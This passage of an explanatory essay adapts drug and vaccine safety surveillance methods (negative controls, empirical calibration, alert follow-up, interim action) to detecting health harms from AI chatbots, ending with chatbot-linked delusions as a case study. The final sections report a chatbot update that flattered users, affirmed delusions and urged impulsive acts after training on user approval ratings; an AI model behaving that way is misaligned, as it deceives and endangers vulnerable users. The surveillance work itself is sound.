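*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* uses simulated data to show the problem. About 30% of people use a harmless product, about 3% have the outcome, and a weak hidden factor makes both more likely. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around a relative risk above 1, which is about 1.17 with the simulation's figures.

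Adding more studies doesn't help either if nobody knows how biased they are. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) considers a researcher who has one randomised experiment and many observational studies of the same effect. If the researcher knows nothing about the observational studies' biases, the best estimate is the experiment's result, however many studies there are. Estimating the average bias from those same studies leaves the estimate unchanged but shrinks its stated margin of error, which creates false confidence. The studies become useful only when the researcher has measured the bias of similar studies on questions with known answers.

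### Choosing negative controls

A negative control is an exposure and an outcome with no causal link between them, so an unbiased study would give a relative risk of 1, apart from chance. Analysts run the same analysis on the control as on their main question, and any departure from 1 beyond chance is bias. To create a control, they can change either the product or the outcome in the main question and keep the other the same.

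In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) chose negative controls by keeping the outcome fixed and varying the drug. They started with every drug that had a current US label. They then dropped a drug if its label mentioned the outcome, a reference book on drug-induced disease listed it as a cause, or a published study had found it to be one. This left 37 drugs for acute liver injury and 67 for bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

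In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) used negative controls that paired real vaccines with conditions the vaccines are not believed to cause. They listed conditions about as common and severe as suspected vaccine side effects, and clinical experts narrowed the list to 93, including bruised toes.

A control must also be susceptible to bias. The 2014 paper explains why a random variable makes a poor control, using the last digit of someone's zip code as an example. The digit causes no illness, but it is also unrelated to the person's health or habits, so it would give a relative risk near 1 even in a badly biased study.

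### Calibrating the test

Each negative control gives an estimate of ln RR, the natural logarithm of the relative risk, with its own standard error (SE), which measures random error. Analysts fit a normal distribution to the biases behind these estimates, after allowing for the scatter that chance alone would produce. Its mean, m, is the average bias, and its standard deviation, s, measures how much the bias varies from one control to another. The test for a new outcome then becomes

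z = (ln RR − m) / √(s² + SE²)

This method is called empirical calibration. An ordinary test assumes that the study has no bias, which is the special case where m and s are both zero.

Suppose a study finds a relative risk of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.03. Since ln 1.3 is 0.262, the ordinary test gives

z = 0.262 / 0.03 ≈ 8.7

and chance would almost never produce such a result. Now suppose the negative controls give m = 0.05 and s = 0.15. Even in an infinitely large study, harmless outcomes would then have relative risks anywhere from 0.78 to 1.41, with 5% falling outside that range. The calibrated test gives

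z = (0.262 − 0.05) / √(0.15² + 0.03²) ≈ 1.4

The p-value is about 0.08, so there is no alert. More data would hardly change this, because s does not shrink. Even with no random error, z would rise only from 1.39 to 1.42, and no relative risk below about 1.35 could raise an alert.

Calibration matters less in small studies, where most of the error is random. With 20 cases when 10 were expected, the standard error is about 0.22, and calibrating with the same m and s reduces z from 3.1 to 2.4, which is still enough for an alert.

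The conditional tree scan corrects for m, the excess that all outcomes share, but not for s, the variation between them.

### How often harmless drugs looked harmful

In the 2014 study, Schuemie and colleagues reproduced three published analyses as closely as they could in other databases. One had linked isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, to liver injury. The other two had linked antidepressants to bleeding, and the researchers repeated them for one antidepressant, sertraline. After getting similar results, they applied each design to its negative controls.

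| Design | Harmless drugs with enough data | Significant before calibration | Significant after | m | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid, compared with other patients | 34 | 17 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Sertraline, case-control | 46 | 33 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Sertraline, self-controlled | 46 | 33 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

About two significant results in each row would be normal. In the case-control design, which compares the past drug use of people with and without the illness, m corresponds to a relative risk of about 2.5. Sertraline's estimate was 2.2, so it looked no worse than a typical harmless drug, and calibration raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71. In the self-controlled design, calibration raised it to 0.84. The isoniazid result remained significant, with an odds ratio of 4.0 and a calibrated p-value of 0.01.

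In the case-control analysis, m fell only to 0.76 when the researchers left out six bleeding controls that might have been unsuitable. These were treatments for ulcers or anaemia, which patients with a bleeding stomach are likely to take anyway.

They also collected effect estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies, 82% of which were statistically significant. If these studies had a bias with m = 0 and s = 0.25, only 38% of the total would remain significant, so about 54% of the significant findings would lose significance. This widely quoted figure depends on an assumed bias, since nobody had run negative controls for those studies. The assumed bias is milder than the bias they measured in their own three designs, but those measurements came from only two databases.

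A much smaller bias can still mislead in a large study. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* compared people whose records mentioned stress with others, so it is a fairly close parallel to a study of distressed chatbot users. Its typical bias was only about 6%, yet 10 of its 22 negative controls were significantly associated with documented stress, even at a strict threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the negative controls had a significant association, and neither did any of the eight skin diseases it studied.

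### Which vaccine designs were biased

The 2022 evaluation covered 25 variants of the common designs, six groups of vaccines and four US databases. The results for bruised toes show how much the choice of design can matter. In the four weeks after vaccination against the 2009 pandemic flu, 14 people in one database had a bruised toe. The previous year's rate implied 3.4 cases, so the relative risk was 4.08, and MaxSPRT raised an alert. A self-controlled analysis of the same database gave a relative risk of 1.07.

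Across all the controls, most designs raised false alerts far more than 5% of the time. Case-control designs and comparisons with past rates usually made vaccines look harmful. Schuemie and colleagues think the main reason was that vaccinated people were more prone to illness in general, and adjusting for age and sex didn't correct for this.

Comparisons with unvaccinated people could be wrong in either direction. Vaccines tended to look harmful if the researchers started following the unvaccinated group on a random day, and protective if they started on the day of a visit to a doctor, probably because people visiting a doctor are sicker than average. Matching on every variable in the records did not remove the bias.

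Self-controlled designs generally did best, but they were badly biased in the sertraline study. In *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a self-controlled study of antibiotics in three databases, the negative controls had average relative risks of 1.18 to 1.31. Analysts therefore need to measure the bias again for each combination of product, design and database.

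### Combining calibration with repeated testing

MaxSPRT controls false alarms only if the comparison is unbiased. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how to correct for bias as well. At each look, analysts refit m and s from the negative controls. A program then simulates a harmless product many times, each time drawing a bias at random from the fitted distribution and adjusting the number of cases to match. It uses these simulations to find the critical value that keeps false alarms at 5%. This value changes from one look to the next as analysts learn more about the bias.

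The paper tested this on nine months of records from the same flu vaccination campaign, checking the data each month with the same 93 controls. The table gives the share of controls that raised a false alert.

| Adjustment | Comparison with past rates | Self-controlled design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

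In the comparison with past rates, correcting for bias helped more than correcting for repeated looks. A system that corrects for repeated looks but ignores bias may therefore have dealt with the smaller problem. The percentages are uncertain because 5.4% is only five of 93 controls.

### What calibration costs

Calibration reduces false alarms but also makes real harms harder to detect. With m = 0.05 and s = 0.15, a product that truly raises a risk by 30% would have only a 54% chance of triggering an alert, even with unlimited data. The chance would be 33% for a 20% increase and nearly 100% for a doubling.

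Calibration severely reduces sensitivity when the study design is badly biased. In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues describe an unadjusted comparison of two painkillers in which no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration, whatever the sample size. When they matched patients on propensity scores, most of the bias disappeared and calibration changed the results little. They argue that the lost sensitivity reflects the weakness of the data and design, which an ordinary p-value hides.

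In the vaccine evaluation, the researchers planned to measure how many months each design needed to detect 80% of real effects. They lowered the target to 50% because almost no design reached 80% within the study period. After calibration, self-controlled designs were usually the fastest, but comparisons with past rates were faster for large effects, such as a fourfold risk, because they use the data efficiently enough to make up for their bias. No design could clearly detect very small effects, even in the largest databases.

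The researchers created these "real" effects by multiplying the estimates for negative controls by 1.5, 2 or 4. This method assumes, among other things, that analysts have chosen the right period after vaccination, so detection would probably be slower in practice.

An agency that cannot accept such delays could raise its threshold for a calibrated p-value from 0.05 to, say, 0.20. It would get more false alarms, but because the p-values are calibrated, it would know roughly how many to expect.

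### Whether the controls share the bias

Calibration assumes that the bias in the question of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, object that nobody knows how well this assumption holds in real studies. In their simulations, mild violations made calibration too conservative, while extreme ones produced too many false alarms. They conclude that routine use is premature and prefer to describe random and systematic error separately.

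Older drugs may be poor controls for a new drug, because doctors may prescribe the new drug to different patients. In one of their simulations, the harmless older drugs had an average odds ratio of 3, while the study of the new drug had little bias. Calibration would then hide a real harm.

In reply, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues called these conditions unrealistic. A researcher who saw an odds ratio of 3 for harmless drugs would abandon the design, and in real studies the biases vary widely in both directions. When the team calibrated each control using only the others, about 5% were statistically significant, as expected. Analysts of a new drug can also pair that drug with unrelated outcomes as controls.

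The reply concedes that this check covers only the controls, and that there is no evidence the assumption holds for other questions. The later paper on MaxSPRT calls the assumption "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. That is a good argument against ordinary p-values, which assume no bias, but it doesn't show that any particular calibrated result is correct.

In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) independently used simulations to test the version of empirical calibration that shifts and widens confidence intervals. Under most kinds of bias, calibration increased the share of intervals that contained the true effect, but it did not consistently move the estimates closer to the truth. The improvements were small when the controls were unsuitable.

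An older alternative uses one or a few controls chosen to share the suspected bias. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Negative controls and how to use them*. Researchers list the likely hidden confounders of the outcome they care about, look for a control that shares them, and decide beforehand what would count as a null result. Unlike calibration with 50 to 100 controls, this requires knowing where the bias comes from. Using both methods would be sensible for an alert about chatbots and depression, because loneliness is an obvious confounder of depression but has little to do with a control outcome such as bruised toes.

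### Negative controls for AI

For an old drug, decades of labels, trials and textbooks support the claim that it does not cause a given illness. Chatbots have no such record, so analysts have to reason about what a chatbot could and could not do. These are some candidates:

| Candidate | Bias it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bruised toes, ingrown toenails | Users see doctors more or less often than non-users | The chatbot itself may affect whether they go |
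| Emergency surgery for appendicitis | Errors in linkage or insurance coverage | Little connection with loneliness or distress |
| The same illness before the person used any chatbot | Lasting differences between users and non-users | Misses anything that changed when use began |
| A false release date | Seasons and trends in the records | No launch publicity or new customers |
| Use of an unrelated app | Differences in age, income and habits | The app may have effects of its own |

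**Outcomes a chatbot could not plausibly cause.** A chatbot can change the number of bruised toes on record without causing any, by telling someone with a bruised toe to see a doctor or reassuring them enough to stay at home. Bots and colleagues require that an exposure not cause its control outcome even indirectly, and almost any diagnosis that begins with a patient's decision to seek care could fail that test. Inherited conditions, which no chatbot can cause, also fail it because a user may ask for a genetic test after a conversation about symptoms.

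Such controls can still be useful if the chatbot changes how often the suspected harm is recorded by the same proportion as it does for the controls. If using the chatbot makes every diagnosis 20% more likely to appear in the records, the controls will have an average relative risk of 1.2, and calibration will correctly remove the excess. But advice about seeing a doctor probably affects the recording of minor complaints much more than that of emergencies.

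Suppose a chatbot raises emergency admissions for some illness by 30%, with a standard error of 0.03, and raises diagnoses of minor complaints by 20%. Suppose s is 0.1. If analysts calibrate with minor complaints, m is 0.18 and z is only 0.8, so they miss the harm. If they calibrate with unrelated emergencies that have an average relative risk of 1, z is 2.5 and they get an alert. If the chatbot instead replaces a fifth of visits for minor complaints, calibrating with those complaints makes m −0.22, and an emergency outcome that the chatbot doesn't affect, with a relative risk of 1, gets a z of 2.1 and triggers a false alert.

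Analysts should therefore calibrate estimates for emergencies with other emergencies, and estimates for diagnoses made at ordinary appointments with other such diagnoses. Appendicitis is a good candidate for the first group because nearly everyone who has it ends up in hospital. Road injuries are a poor candidate because lost sleep from using the AI could cause them.

*The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a form of calibration that allows for some invalid controls. In simulations, it detected real effects more often than the standard method. It would help if a chatbot affected a few of the controls, but probably not if the chatbot changed how often people see a doctor for nearly all the control conditions.

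Events from before a model's release can serve as negative controls, because a chatbot cannot cause an illness that someone had before using it. Suppose people who started using a chatbot in 2024 were 1.25 times as likely as non-users to have had a diagnosis of depression in 2021. If their relative risk of depression after they started is 1.3, most of the excess existed before they used the chatbot.

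The 2021 diagnoses are probably the best control for loneliness and other lasting differences, because they share the confounder and the chatbot cannot have affected them. Other outcomes that depend on loneliness are doubtful controls because a chatbot may make people more or less lonely.

Diagnoses used as negative controls must date from before the person's first use of any chatbot, not just of the version under study. Deaths can't serve as controls, because everyone who later used the model was alive when it came out. Analysts must also leave the control diagnoses out of their matching. If they match users and non-users on depression in 2021, the two groups will have similar rates of depression that year even if they still differ in other ways.

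Using past events as negative controls cannot detect biases that begin later, such as reverse causation or extra diagnoses prompted by news stories. Tests with false release dates have a similar limit. Analysts can pretend a model came out on each of 50 earlier dates and count how often their before-and-after comparison raises an alert, but none of those dates had the publicity of a real launch.

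Analysts could use an unrelated app as a negative control, for example by testing whether new users of a weather app also appear to have more of the suspected illness. But nearly everyone checks the weather, so this test may reveal little about the bias in a study of chatbot users. People who take up a late-night game or a dating app may be more like heavy chatbot users, but those apps could themselves affect sleep or loneliness. The more closely an app's users resemble chatbot users, the harder it is to be sure that the app is harmless. Many apps also now contain a chatbot, so their users may be exposed to the suspected cause.

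Developers can also randomly divide users into two groups, give both the same version, and run the whole analysis as if the versions differed. If this produces more alerts than expected by chance, the logs, the linkage or the program has a fault. This test cannot detect confounding between users and non-users.

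## Checking an alert before acting on it

Even after calibration, an alert may come from a coding error or from confounding that the negative controls didn't share. Signal refinement therefore starts with the quickest and easiest checks, and only the few alerts that remain get a full study. Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025) write in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* that these early checks should keep attention away from alerts that plainly aren't causal, without trying to determine causation.

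| Check | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|
| Data and coding | The excess disappears when investigators correct an error |
| Known effects and reason for use | The effect is known and no more common or severe than expected, or people use the product because they have the condition |
| Case histories | Most of the illnesses began before exposure or were not genuine new cases |
| Other comparisons and time windows | The excess disappears in a comparison that suits the suspected harm |
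| Another database | A database large enough to show the effect does not show it |
| Designed study | The estimate is precise enough to exclude any harm that would matter |

### Errors in the data

Investigators first need to save the records behind the alert. Sentinel's partners replace their data as often as every three months, and a patient's identifier may change when they do. Cole, Kulldorff and colleagues (2016), in *Infrastructure for Evaluation of Statistical Alerts Arising from Vaccine Safety Data Mining*, describe a program that freezes these records at each partner so investigators can find the same patients later.

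The next task is to check the data, the basic counts and the analysis program, as *Framework for Assessment of Signal Refinement Positive Results* (McClure, Raebel and colleagues, 2012) recommends. Many apparent harms disappear when somebody compares the diagnosis codes with the medical records. A code may refer to a follow-up visit for an old illness, or to a disease the doctor was only trying to rule out. For some conditions, as few as 20% of the coded events are real.

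Changes in how data is recorded can reverse a result. When researchers tested the Vaccine Safety Datalink's methods on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. Davis thinks the health plans had probably improved their data collection over those years. Once the researchers adjusted for the trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. A developer could create a similar error if, on the day of a release, it changed how it measured chatbot use.

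### Known effects and the reason for use

Under a process Sentinel proposed in slides from Duke University (2020), FDA drug-safety staff would classify each alert and compare it with trial results and the prescribing information. Nausea among people taking semaglutide, for example, is a known side effect and needs no further investigation. But investigators also have to check whether the effect is larger than expected. The Datalink's MMRV alert mattered because a known side effect was twice as common after MMRV as after separate injections.

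This check would close fewer alerts for chatbots, which have no label listing side effects and their rates. Investigators could still consider why people use them, since we would expect more insomnia among late-night users even if the chatbot were harmless.

### Reading case histories

Reading full medical charts for every alert is too slow and expensive, so Cole and colleagues built a tool that retrieves a short history for each patient. The history lists diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions by the number of days before or after exposure. The tool replaces identifiers and can remove birth dates and postcodes.

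Researchers tested the tool on the MMR and MMRV vaccines, for which a scan had produced 30 alerts. One alert was for nausea and vomiting 5 to 9 days after MMRV, with 14 cases against about 3.5 expected. A composite history based on these cases shows how such an alert can arise. A one-year-old girl receives the vaccine at a routine visit. Four days later, a doctor diagnoses an infection of the stomach and bowel. On the seventh day, she is admitted to hospital overnight with dehydration and vomiting. The infection is the more likely cause, but the scan counted only the vomiting because the researchers had removed infections from the outcome tree.

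The FDA used the same kind of history to examine the erenumab alert for "other specified cerebrovascular disease", a leftover category for disorders of the brain's blood vessels. The Sentinel Operations Center reported that, after the review, suspicion that the drug was the cause was low. The Sentinel Initiative's *Aimovig (Erenumab) & Signal Identification* records that the FDA decided none of the erenumab alerts needed further evaluation or action.

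Case histories are less useful for judging a common illness. If a product raises a risk by a factor of RR, the share of exposed cases that would not have occurred without it is

(RR − 1) / RR

if the product only adds cases and doesn't bring forward ones that would have happened anyway. For a doubled risk, the share is half. For a 20% increase, it is only a sixth, so five in six patients would have fallen ill anyway, and many of their histories would contain a convincing alternative cause. Investigators should therefore also read histories from the comparison group, preferably without knowing who was exposed. An alternative cause weakens the alert only if it is more common among the exposed patients.

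### Changing the comparison

An excess of cases at one particular time after exposure is harder to attribute to lasting differences between people. In the test by Cole and colleagues, 290 young children had convulsions in the eight weeks after MMR vaccination, 80 of them on days 7 to 10, when about 21 were expected. *H1N1 and seasonal influenza vaccine safety in the vaccine safety datalink project* describes how analysts followed up alerts during the 2009–10 flu season by looking for clusters in time and adjusting for confounders that changed over the season.

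McClure and colleagues also suggest trying other comparison groups and finer adjustments for age, season or chronic illness. Analysts should write down which comparisons and adjustments they will try beforehand, because someone who tries enough of them can usually find one in which the harm disappears. They must also choose comparisons that could detect the suspected harm. For instance, a null result from a self-controlled design would not justify closing an alert about a slowly developing dependency.

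If the excess persists, analysts can calculate how much hidden bias would be needed to explain it. In the earlier example, loneliness triples the risk of an illness and 20% of the comparison group are lonely. If a share p of chatbot users are lonely, a harmless chatbot will have an apparent relative risk of

(1 + 2p) / 1.4

Loneliness alone could produce a relative risk of 1.5 if 55% of users were lonely, which is conceivable for a companion chatbot. A relative risk of 2 would require 90% of users to be lonely, so loneliness alone would be a poor explanation for a risk that high.

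### Repeating the analysis and designing a study

A second database is useful partly because a scan exaggerates the effects it finds. In a scan of 2,000 outcomes with 10 cases expected for each, an alert requires about 26 cases. Every alert therefore has an estimated relative risk of at least 2.6, even if the true figure is 1.5. In a second database of the same size, a true relative risk of 1.5 has only a 43% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so one failure to repeat the result should not close the alert.

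Analysts who have no second database may want to test the alert on the data that produced it. *Re-using Mini-Sentinel data following rapid assessments of potential safety signals*, a report by an FDA committee, allows this under certain conditions when there was little or no suspicion of the harm before the first analysis. It recommends a study with its own protocol when suspicion was already strong.

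Other researchers later examined a related question about erenumab in commercial insurance claims. NeurologyLive reports that they studied 108,019 patients, comparing 19,220 who took erenumab with others who took similar antibodies or botulinum toxin, and found similar risks of heart attack and stroke over 36 months. But a second database can produce the same error as the first if the same confounding affects both.

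A designed study can check an alert by confirming each diagnosis and collecting information on confounders that the first analysis lacked. The Sentinel Operations Center describes two suspected harms that were first raised outside the Sentinel system. Registry data had suggested that the wakefulness drugs modafinil and armodafinil might cause heart defects in babies exposed before birth, but two Sentinel analyses found no association. In the second case, a published report described severe low blood sugar in an infant taking a beta-blocker. Sentinel data on how often this happened, together with other case reports and poison-centre records, led the FDA to add a warning to all beta-blockers.

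### How alerts have fared

The best-documented record comes from the Vaccine Safety Datalink. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes chosen beforehand. Of the ten alerts, nine were false, and the other, the MMRV alert, changed national policy. If each of the 25 to 35 tests had a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would explain only one or two of the nine false alerts. The other causes included inaccurate background rates, changes in coding, miscoded diagnoses, confounding and unsuitable comparison groups. The researchers corrected some of these problems for the future but consider others unavoidable.

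Broad searches for unknown harms have produced less. Norén and colleagues describe a pilot review of about 500 alerts from the records of British general practitioners. Reviewers closed more than 400 at the first stage, some because the side effect was already known. They examined a few of the rest in detail and found no new side effects, but they did find delayed diagnoses and patients who had been prescribed a drug they should not have received. The two formal investigations that followed the FDA's later scans ended once the agency had reviewed the information it already had.

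Norén and colleagues also cite a review of more than 2,400 signals about medicines from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9%, or about 70, were based on epidemiological data, and in most of those the data served to test a suspicion from another source. This may mean that scanning adds little to reports from doctors and patients. Consistent with this, a European project found that searches of health records produced a higher rate of false positives than searches of case reports.

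Alternatively, there may have been little left to find, because the FDA's pilot scans covered drugs that had already been through trials and several years of use. The review ended in 2019, before the agency began scanning routinely, so the 2.9% reflects what regulators used at the time more than what scans can find. Finding nothing can also be useful. After a new meningitis vaccine went on sale in 2005, doctors reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Davis recalls that the Datalink's weekly data showed no increase, which helped vaccination continue while researchers planned a larger study.

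The value of such reassurance depends on the amount of data. If analysts expect 10 cases and observe 10, the 95% interval still allows a relative risk of up to 1.84. With 100 expected and 100 observed, the upper limit falls to 1.22. The record so far supports using scanning to estimate how large a harm could be, but gives little reason to expect many discoveries about well-studied drugs. Chatbots may be different. No drug-style trials have looked for their effects on health, so more of their harms, if they have any, could still be unknown.

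### How many alerts are real

The share of alerts that are real depends on the number of real harms, the power to detect them and the false-alert rate:

share real = (real harms × power) / (real harms × power + harmless outcomes × false-alert rate)

The table uses an example scan of 2,000 outcomes, with 10 cases expected for each. Five of the outcomes are real harms whose risk has doubled. The last column adds 100 harmless outcomes whose risk appears to have doubled because of confounding.

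| p-value required for each outcome | Cases needed | Real alerts, on average | False alerts from chance | Share real with no confounding | Share real with confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 4.2 | 97 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 22 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 56% | 5% |
| 0.000025 | 26 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 94% | 5% |

A stricter threshold removes false alerts caused by chance but not those caused by confounding, because a risk that only looks doubled triggers an alert as easily as one that really is. With ten times as many users, all five real harms and all 100 confounded outcomes would pass the strictest threshold, so 5 of 105 alerts would be real. If the product had 50 real harms, a third of the alerts would be real.

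Follow-up can therefore cost far more than the scan. Suppose the first checks take two working days per alert and close 60 of the 105. New comparisons take 10 days each and close another 30. The remaining 15 alerts, including the five real ones, each need a study that takes 200 days of work. The total is

(105 × 2) + (45 × 10) + (15 × 200) = 3,660 days

or about 730 days for each real harm. Sending every alert straight to a study would take 21,000 days. The cheaper route has a risk, however. If each of the two rounds of checks wrongly closes a tenth of the real alerts, only about four of the five harms will reach a study.

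Real scans can produce a similar workload. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* reports 71 alerts for just four drugs, though alerts on neighbouring branches often concern the same patients. Without money for follow-up, suspicions may accumulate untested. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) looked for studies that had tested 56 suspected side effects that other researchers had published after analysing case reports, and found none. Norén and colleagues suggest giving priority to alerts that have strong evidence or involve severe or preventable harm, many users or vulnerable patients.

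### What investigators can do with an AI model

Someone investigating a chatbot may be able to read the exposure itself, whereas someone investigating a drug may know only that the patient collected the tablets. With the user's consent or legal authority, the chatbot investigator could see what the person asked, what the model replied and how long the conversation lasted. The messages may also show when symptoms began. If someone already described a conspiracy in their first message, the chatbot did not start the belief, although it may have made it worse. As with medical histories, investigators should also read conversations from similar users who stayed well.

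They can also rerun the same input on the same model. This requires the original weights, system prompt, memory, settings and any results from outside tools. Developers would have to save all of these because models change or disappear quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but weights alone would not be enough to reproduce a conversation that depended on the user's stored memories.

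A model's replies to the same input vary, so investigators need to run that input many times. If a dangerous reply appears in 3% of runs, 100 runs have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Long conversations are harder to repeat, because the user's later messages responded to the model's earlier ones. For each of the model's turns, investigators can give it the original conversation up to that point and compare only its next reply with the original.

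They can then change one component at a time. In this invented example, they test 1,000 saved conversations after an update that changed both the model and its system prompt:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 dangerous replies | 12 dangerous replies |
| New model | 11 dangerous replies | 60 dangerous replies |

Neither change has much effect alone, but together they produce about six times as many dangerous replies. The developer could fix this by reversing either one. Nobody can separate the causes of a drug's effect on a past patient in this way.

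Developers can also withdraw a version from a random group of users. When OpenAI reversed a ChatGPT update in April 2025, it did so for everyone, which left no comparison group. Suppose a developer with ten million users suspects that a version doubles the risk of an illness that normally affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, and returns a random half of them to the old version. Over four weeks, it should see about 77 cases among those who keep the new version and 38 among those who went back. The health records may take months to arrive, but the experiment needs only four weeks if the extra risk ends soon after people stop using the version. The experiment would miss a harm that persists after they stop.

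### Why a dangerous reply does not prove an injury

Reproducing a dangerous reply shows that the model can give it, but not that the reply harmed the user. The user may have ignored it or already been ill. The illness may even have caused the reply, if it led the user to write messages that made the model agree with strange beliefs.

Suppose investigators find such replies in the conversations of 30 out of 100 patients. If they also find them for 30 out of 100 similar users who stayed well, the replies are not associated with the illness. If they find them for only 10 of the well users, there is an association, but the patients may have prompted more of these replies because they were already unwell. A better comparison would use the randomness in the model's replies as a natural experiment. It would match people on what they had written before the reply, then follow those who received a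 dangerous reply and those who, by chance, received a safe one.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and clear a model because they can't find a dangerous reply. If the harm comes from lost sleep or friendships, every message may look harmless when they replay it.

### Acting before there is proof

Suppose a study of an alert takes six months and the company plans to replace the suspected version in eight. Even if the study proves the harm, acting on the result can prevent cases only in the last two months. Somebody therefore has to decide what to do while the study runs.

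Vaccine regulators have also had to decide whether to act on an alert before it was confirmed. In July 1999, after reports of bowel obstruction in infants, the CDC recommended postponing use of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield while studies continued. Those studies found that the risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination was more than 20 times as high as in unvaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. By then, over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose, according to Davis. More would have received it if the CDC had waited for the full results.

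Interim action can itself do harm. An older model may give worse medical advice, and people who lose a chatbot may switch to a more dangerous one. A simple rule is to act if

chance the alert is real × harm prevented if it is real > harm caused by acting

For a chatbot with ten million users, a version that doubles the risk of the same illness would cause about 500 extra cases in six months. The other figures in the table are invented.

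| Action for six months | Cases prevented if the alert is real | Cases caused by the action | Worthwhile if the chance the alert is real exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the length of sessions | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Return to the previous version | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Withdraw the chatbot completely | 500 | 200 | 40% |

In the earlier scan, 5 of the 105 alerts were real, so only the limit on sessions was worthwhile at that stage. After two rounds of checks, 5 of the remaining 15 were real. Returning to the previous version would then prevent about 167 cases on average and cause 50, but complete withdrawal would still do more harm than good. If the harm is death and acting on the alert makes the product less convenient, the decision should weigh how serious each outcome is instead of counting cases.

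No one will know these figures precisely, but rough estimates are enough to separate minor, reversible measures from drastic ones. The developer should agree on the thresholds with an outside body before release, because after an alert the developer has a financial reason to call the evidence weak. Each measure also needs a review date and a statement of what evidence would end it, or restrictions prompted by false alerts will become permanent.

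If the suspected harm is moderate, the developer can withdraw the version from users in random order. This protects some users immediately, and comparing them with the rest provides evidence about whether the version causes the harm. If the version is suspected of causing deaths, the developer should withdraw it from everyone and study the saved copy. That study is still worth finishing because the next version may have the same fault.

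## Chatbots and delusions as a test case

Since 2025, doctors, relatives and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite the evidence. It is a common symptom of psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis, and nobody has established that chatbots cause psychosis, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). The paper describes a typical course that starts with everyday use and gradually moves to unusual beliefs, which the chatbot affirms and amplifies.

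The case is a good test of active surveillance because the suspected harm is serious and has diagnosis codes, and the products have hundreds of millions of users. Enough is also known about how people noticed it to compare that with how an active system would have looked for it.

### From a warning to clinical data

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that the conversations seem real and that the technology is complex enough to leave room for paranoid explanations, according to the summary in *The Parallel Consultation*. Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the warning sounded speculative at the time. But users, and especially their relatives, began contacting Østergaard about such cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent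 need for research on AI chatbots*. Their reports amounted to a kind of passive surveillance, although they went to one professor instead of an authority.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. Users had complained that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). By July there were enough press accounts for a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025). In August a support group, the Human Line Project, began collecting accounts through an online form. The first count from a large psychiatric service followed in November, more than two years after the original warning.

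At least one psychiatrist had therefore foreseen the harm. But apparently nobody had listed it as an outcome to watch, so for surveillance purposes it was still unanticipated.

### What OpenAI tested before the April update

According to OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

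| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious use, plus answers about suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers found it "slightly" off |

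None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but neither had become part of the release process. A few testers were uneasy, but the company went ahead with the release because the numbers were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial failed because it measured approval, and people may approve of a chatbot that agrees with them. The harmful change therefore counted in the update's favour. Measuring psychosis as well would not have helped much. If 100,000 people had tried the new version for two weeks, about one would have had a first episode of psychosis anyway.

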